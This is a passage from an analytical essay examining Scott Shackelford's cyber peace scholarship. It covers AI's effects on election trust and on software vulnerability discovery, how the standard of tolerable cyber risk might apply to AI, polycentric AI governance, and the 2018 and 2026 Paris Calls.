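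AI may damage trust more than it changes election results. During the 2024 campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were AI fakes, though thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage that observers call the "liar's dividend." Simon and Altay cite a finding that people across 40 countries were good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news, which makes this problem more plausible. The Brennan Center identifies no measurable effect of deepfakes on election results but warns that they can erode trust.

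This supports the editors' broader concern better than their remarks on AI do. They note that the Department of Homeland Security called the 2020 American election among the most secure in history, yet record distrust followed. Secure voting machines do not help much if people refuse to believe the count. But the editors also warn that democracies may be tempted to silence legitimate dissent in the name of fighting disinformation, and exaggerated fear of AI would add to that temptation.

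Shackelford seems to have spoken publicly about deepfakes only occasionally since 2023. In April 2024 he described fabricated media as a threat in the Indiana Daily Student's *Holcomb signs bill requiring election campaign communications with fabricated media to include disclaimer* (2024). Requiring a disclaimer fits his older preference for combining law with other tools, though it may not achieve much. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that he was not sure AI-specific laws made much difference. Shackelford does not appear to have published a detailed account of AI-enabled attacks since 2023, apart from his 2024 comment and the introduction he co-wrote.

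### Software flaws and tolerable risk

The evidence that AI has changed computer security is much stronger than the evidence that it has changed elections. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the model that the National Security Agency later reportedly used. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and that it could combine several flaws into one attack. Anthropic did not release the model generally. WashU's *Managing Mythos* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large technology and finance companies access so that they could strengthen their defenses first.

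Cloudflare, which protects more than 24 million active websites, was one of the companies that used Mythos. According to LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box*, it found 2,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos within a month, whereas its program for paying outside hackers to report flaws had led to 359 repairs since 2014. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates Mythos's advantage, because the first counts flaws found and the second counts flaws fixed. But the difference between finding and fixing is itself the problem, since companies can now find flaws faster than they can repair them.

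Hurried repairs also cause damage. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, United and Delta Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and others. Officials did not blame criminals or hostile governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), the cybersecurity scholar Adam Segal attributed many of the company outages to organizations rushing to patch flaws before anyone could exploit them. He distinguished these outages from intrusions, including apparent ones at the FBI and CIA, some of which seemed aimed at stealing data.

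AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and more common. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) draws that conclusion from research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, and CSIS agrees that the urgent problem is more mundane than fully autonomous attacks. Attackers also no longer need the highest technical skill to work across every stage of an attack, from the first probe to the theft of data, according to Anthropic's analysis of misuse.

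These developments are relevant to Shackelford's standard of comparable risk, under which online threats should fall to the level of other risks that businesses and countries manage. He does not appear to have applied the standard to them, so the application that follows extends his idea.

The standard works best when risks change slowly. A shop can insure against fire because next year's fires will probably resemble last year's. If AI shortens the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack, past losses become a poor guide to future ones, and a company's risk could become intolerable even if the company changes nothing. The standard would then have to cover how quickly an organization can make repairs as well as how much it has lost.

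An average could also hide who bears the risk. If a break-in costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled labor, a small clinic that could pay a ransom of only $2,000 isn't worth attacking, however bad its security. But the computer scientists Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson, in NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, write that attackers can now carry out some AI-powered attacks for less than a dollar. At that price, the clinic is worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues more generally that organizations with weak defenses have relied on attackers having too little reason to target them. A country's total losses from cyberattacks might stay comparable to its losses from fire even as such clinics faced far more risk than before. Because cyber peace is supposed to include justice as well as safety, the standard should apply to these clinics separately.

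Losses caused by defensive measures should count as well. A passenger whose flight is canceled because of a faulty patch is no better off that day than one whose flight is canceled because of an attack. The patch may still be worth it if it prevents something worse, but a measure that counted only attacks would miss the harm done by hasty repairs.

None of this makes the standard unattainable. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term but could favor defenders later, with investment and cooperation. Security has recovered before. Between 1999 and 2004, worms that exploited insecure Microsoft software caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, according to an estimate cited in Lawfare. Companies and policymakers then pushed Microsoft to make major security changes, and vulnerability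 across the whole system fell. Cappos and Johnson want a similar change in how programmers build software, including programming languages that rule out common memory errors and mathematical proofs that code behaves as intended. But this time many more companies must do the work, and some of the organizations most at risk run old software that they cannot afford to replace.

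## Governing AI through many centres of authority

Shackelford expects rules for AI to develop from below rather than through a single treaty, an idea he first worked out for cybersecurity. In his account, governments and companies copy practices that seem to work and come to expect the same conduct of one another, and lawmakers eventually write some of those expectations into law.

### How shared practice could become law

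In their study of 34 national cybersecurity strategies, Shackelford and Kastelic start from two other scholars' observation that states imitate one another, most of all on national security. A few states, companies or regional bodies adopt a practice early and press others to follow. If enough do, a "norm cascade" may follow, in which the norm spreads quickly, people come to take it for granted, and governments write it into national laws or treaties.

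A norm can also become binding without a treaty, as customary international law. States must follow it widely and do so because they believe the law requires it. If every government warned its neighbors about attacks passing through its networks, but only as a courtesy, there would still be no legal duty to warn. For a new norm, state practice generally has to be "virtually uniform". A norm that never becomes law can still have some force, because a state that accepts it and then breaks it can expect others to demand an explanation.

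To find norms that might be developing in this way, Shackelford and Kastelic searched the strategies for words such as "infrastructure", "crime" and "cooperation", and worked out what share of countries raised each subject. On protecting critical infrastructure, 56 percent mentioned sharing information and 44 percent mentioned partnerships with private companies. Only 24 percent discussed regulating the operators, and 12 percent discussed international partnerships. Almost a third of the strategies did not mention crime. Two-thirds of the countries wanted to redefine or expand the responsibilities of existing government bodies, an aim that countries with strict censorship could share with open democracies.

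These figures show that practice is far from virtually uniform. Even information sharing, the most popular measure for protecting infrastructure, was missing from more than two-fifths of the strategies. A government can also promise to share information far more easily than it can regulate power companies. Shackelford and Kastelic had suspected that the 20 most connected countries would agree more closely than others, but found them much like the G20.

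The two authors call their percentages rough approximations, and some look very rough. They report that 38 percent of the 34 countries, or about 13, wanted stronger law enforcement against cybercrime, but they name only six, while for the smaller group of most connected countries they name ten. They left for later research whether governments had turned their strategies into law and whether those laws had made anyone safer.

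### The same method applied to AI

Shackelford, Asare and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach to AI in *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* They examined more than forty national AI strategies, though their word counts cover only 27. They generally counted one document per country so that governments with several publications would not dominate. They left out regional strategies such as the European Union's. The documents ranged from 3,214 to 65,708 words.

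The researchers chose seven themes from earlier studies and listed keywords for each. They added up the keyword counts for all countries to see which themes were most prominent, and read the documents to find out what governments meant by the words.

| Theme | What the authors found in the strategies |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Many called for it, but Finland noted that nobody had specified what it meant in practice |
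| Accountability | Broad agreement that someone must be responsible for AI, but not on who |
| Security | Several wanted it built in from the start; they disagreed about surveillance |
| Privacy | Probably the widest differences in how countries put a principle into practice |
| Fairness | Usually a short discussion, with little on how to measure it |
| Human-centered design | Common interest in human control over AI, but less agreement on human rights |
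| Public benefit | Health care, education and transportation were the most popular benefits |

Public benefit and accountability took up far more of the text than the other five themes. The authors conclude that states are converging on certain principles, above all public benefit, and that this gives them a basis to cooperate. They find further support in the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. These include human-centered values, transparency, security and accountability, and the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed them.

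The strategies agreed much less on security. China, Singapore and South Korea wanted to use AI to promote security, while France and Canada warned that this could lead to mass surveillance. The authors attribute the difference to cultural attitudes toward collective security and individual privacy. This explanation seems too simple for South Korea, whose privacy law they count among the strictest. A government can restrict how companies use personal data and still want to carry out more surveillance itself.

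### Why similar wording proves little

Some of the apparent agreement may come from the choice of keywords. The accountability list has more than 30 entries, including "law", "framework" and "organization", while the privacy list has ten. Almost any government policy document contains the word "law", whatever it says about responsibility for AI. The public benefit list includes "economy", "services" and "education", which are also common in such documents. These two leading themes might therefore have ranked highest partly because their keywords are more common.

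Shackelford and colleagues acknowledge that many keyword matches in the AI study were false. "Private" usually referred to the private sector, and most of Japan's score for human-centered design came from the phrase "human resources". "Ethical" inflated the count for fairness because governments often used the word without discussing discrimination. At different points they describe "security", "human" and "public" as the most frequent keyword, perhaps because some of these statements refer to only one theme.

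Privacy is the clearest example of governments using similar language but pursuing different policies. Privacy keywords were spread fairly evenly across countries, yet the researchers thought governments' actual policies probably differed most on this theme. Russia's strategy did not mention privacy rights, and those of China and the United States mentioned privacy only in passing. Canada discussed consumer privacy the most, but it was also the exception to the study's one-document rule, with a separate consultation on AI and privacy included.

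A single document can also contain conflicting promises. China's 2017 plan called for stronger discipline against violations of personal privacy, but also for police use of biometric identification and video analysis. The paper does not connect this with the surveillance in Xinjiang. A word count would show that the plan addresses both privacy and security, but not which one prevails when the police want someone's data.

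Researchers could get better evidence by checking specific promises. Uruguay's strategy said the government should make available the algorithms and training data behind AI in public services. Researchers could look up which agencies had done so, and whether outsiders could use what they published.

The authors warn that broad principles can become meaningless, and ask who gets to define what is fair. They consider the effects of earlier cybersecurity strategies unclear. They think separate local, national and private efforts can help if people coordinate them, but otherwise expect gridlock and a "chaotic fracturing of governance". They point out that many technology companies make money by keeping people clicking, and that human rights and autonomy are not part of the usual business model.

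This last doubt is serious for Shackelford's theory because he expects companies to help develop the norms. Companies may copy a practice from one another because it is profitable, even if it harms users. If most of them collect as much personal data as they can, their conduct has converged, but people concerned with human rights would not want to turn it into law.

The AI article shares the polycentric method of Shackelford's work on cyber peace, but it does not present AI governance as part of cyber peace. The term "cyber peace" appears only in the titles of works it cites, though "peace" was one of the keywords for public benefit. The article proposes sustainable development as the goal of international cooperation, which means meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. It cites a 2020 study that found AI could help countries meet 134 targets under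 the UN's Sustainable Development Goals but might hinder 59.

### What Shackelford proposes

Shackelford and Dockery (2019), in *Governing AI*, called for "nested governance", particularly among the United States, the European Union and China. In a nested system, authorities at different levels make rules that fit inside one another. They paid special attention to autonomous vehicles. Under such a system, a city could, for instance, decide where driverless cars may operate, while a national regulator set the safety tests and several countries agreed on what data a car must record for crash investigators. The city could then change its rules without waiting for a new international agreement.

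In the 2022 article, Shackelford and colleagues suggested combining separate AI and cybersecurity strategies into one strategy for data and Internet governance. They feared that policymakers would otherwise keep chasing the latest technology. They wanted researchers to compare national plans with those of cities, states and companies to see whether they shared a vision. They also warned that talk of an AI "race" could encourage countries to neglect ethics and safety, although the article itself opens by describing such a race. These suggestions concern how governments should organize their work, but do not specify what tests an AI model should have to pass or who could stop its release.

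Both articles predate ChatGPT. *How We Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (Trautman, Voss and Shackelford, 2025) covers the effects of generative AI on law, business and society. General-purpose models are harder to fit into nested rules than cars. A city can keep a car off its streets, but one model can help a hospital in one country and a hacker in another, and both governments may lack authority over the company that built it.

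### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international institutions to consider the alternative, a central organization for AI. They argued that it could have more political power than scattered bodies and be more efficient, since governments would not have to follow the same issue through many forums. If well designed, it could also coordinate policy and prevent countries from taking each matter to whichever forum suited them best.

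The three scholars also saw serious risks in a central institution. It might be slow to adapt, and strict rules might keep important countries from joining. They concluded that a good central body could be an improvement, but that a bad one that was hard to replace might be worse than many separate bodies. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies learned to work together.

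One argument for polycentric governance is that when many authorities regulate a new technology, they can try different rules and learn from one another's mistakes. They can also limit one another's power, as the branches and levels of government do under a federal constitution. AI may make such limits more important because it can give great power to whoever controls it, and a single world regulator could abuse that power too.

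These arguments work better for driverless cars than for dangers that cross borders. A city suffers little from its neighbor's bad traffic rules. But if one country lets a company release a model that can break into every major operating system, people everywhere are exposed, however careful their own governments have been. For risks like this, countries need a common minimum standard and some way to enforce it. The water users near Los Angeles could take one another to court, but no court can impose limits on the leading AI powers without their consent.

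Governments could combine common minimum rules with many local authorities. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) treats centralization as separate from how strict monitoring is and from whether private companies lead or share control. A polycentric system could therefore have strict inspections, which a central agency could lack.

Wu (2025) finds that the United States and China, the two biggest AI powers, are partly converging on fragmented AI governance, a comparison Shackelford does not make himself. American states lead in regulation while the federal government takes a limited role. China is more centralized, but its local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policies. Wu attributes the convergence to industry self-governance, in which technology companies increasingly act as co-regulators.

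The existence of many regulators supports the polycentric approach less than it may seem to, because Vincent Ostrom's definition requires them to take account of one another, and they may not. If companies do most of the coordinating, industry may also dominate, as it does at ICANN.

### Two Paris Calls

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. In his 2020 draft on the drive for cyber peace, Shackelford discussed it within a polycentric framework, along with UN work on norms and the Christchurch Call against terrorist content online. The Paris Call suits that framework because governments, companies and civil society groups can all sign it. More than 50 countries and hundreds of companies and other organizations supported it at the start. The United States joined only in 2021, and China and Russia stayed out.

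The signatories support nine principles, including protecting elections from foreign interference, but the Call is not legally binding and has no penalties. One principle is to prevent companies from "hacking back" at attackers for their own purposes or for those of other non-state actors. The American government had endorsed these limits on private hacking, but in 2026 it was organizing a program of private cyber operations against foreign criminals. The program may not violate the principle's wording, since the companies would be acting for a state.

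The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), it was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

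Shackelford does not appear to have compared the two agreements. Far fewer countries back the second, but some of its signers build the most capable models and could carry out its promises themselves. Its promise to share alerts seems more useful than its promise to test, because outsiders can see whether an alert went out after a known incident, while a company that skips a test can say that testing was not appropriate. More countries may join, as the United States eventually joined the first Call, but six are too few to show that a norm is spreading.

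Agreements of this kind will meet more resistance if they limit what states can do to their rivals. In *Building Cyber Peace While Preparing for Cyber War*, a chapter of the 2022 *Cyber Peace* volume, Frédérick Douzet, Aude Géry and François Delerue find that states protect their freedom to attack even as they negotiate norms. The AI strategies also contain evidence of this. Shackelford and colleagues report that American policy strongly emphasized AI for national security, including offensive technology, though they did not examine military AI in detail. They found agreement mostly on uses such as health care and education, where states give up little by cooperating. A norm against offensive AI would be much harder to establish from below, because a government could endorse it publicly and keep building the weapons in secret.
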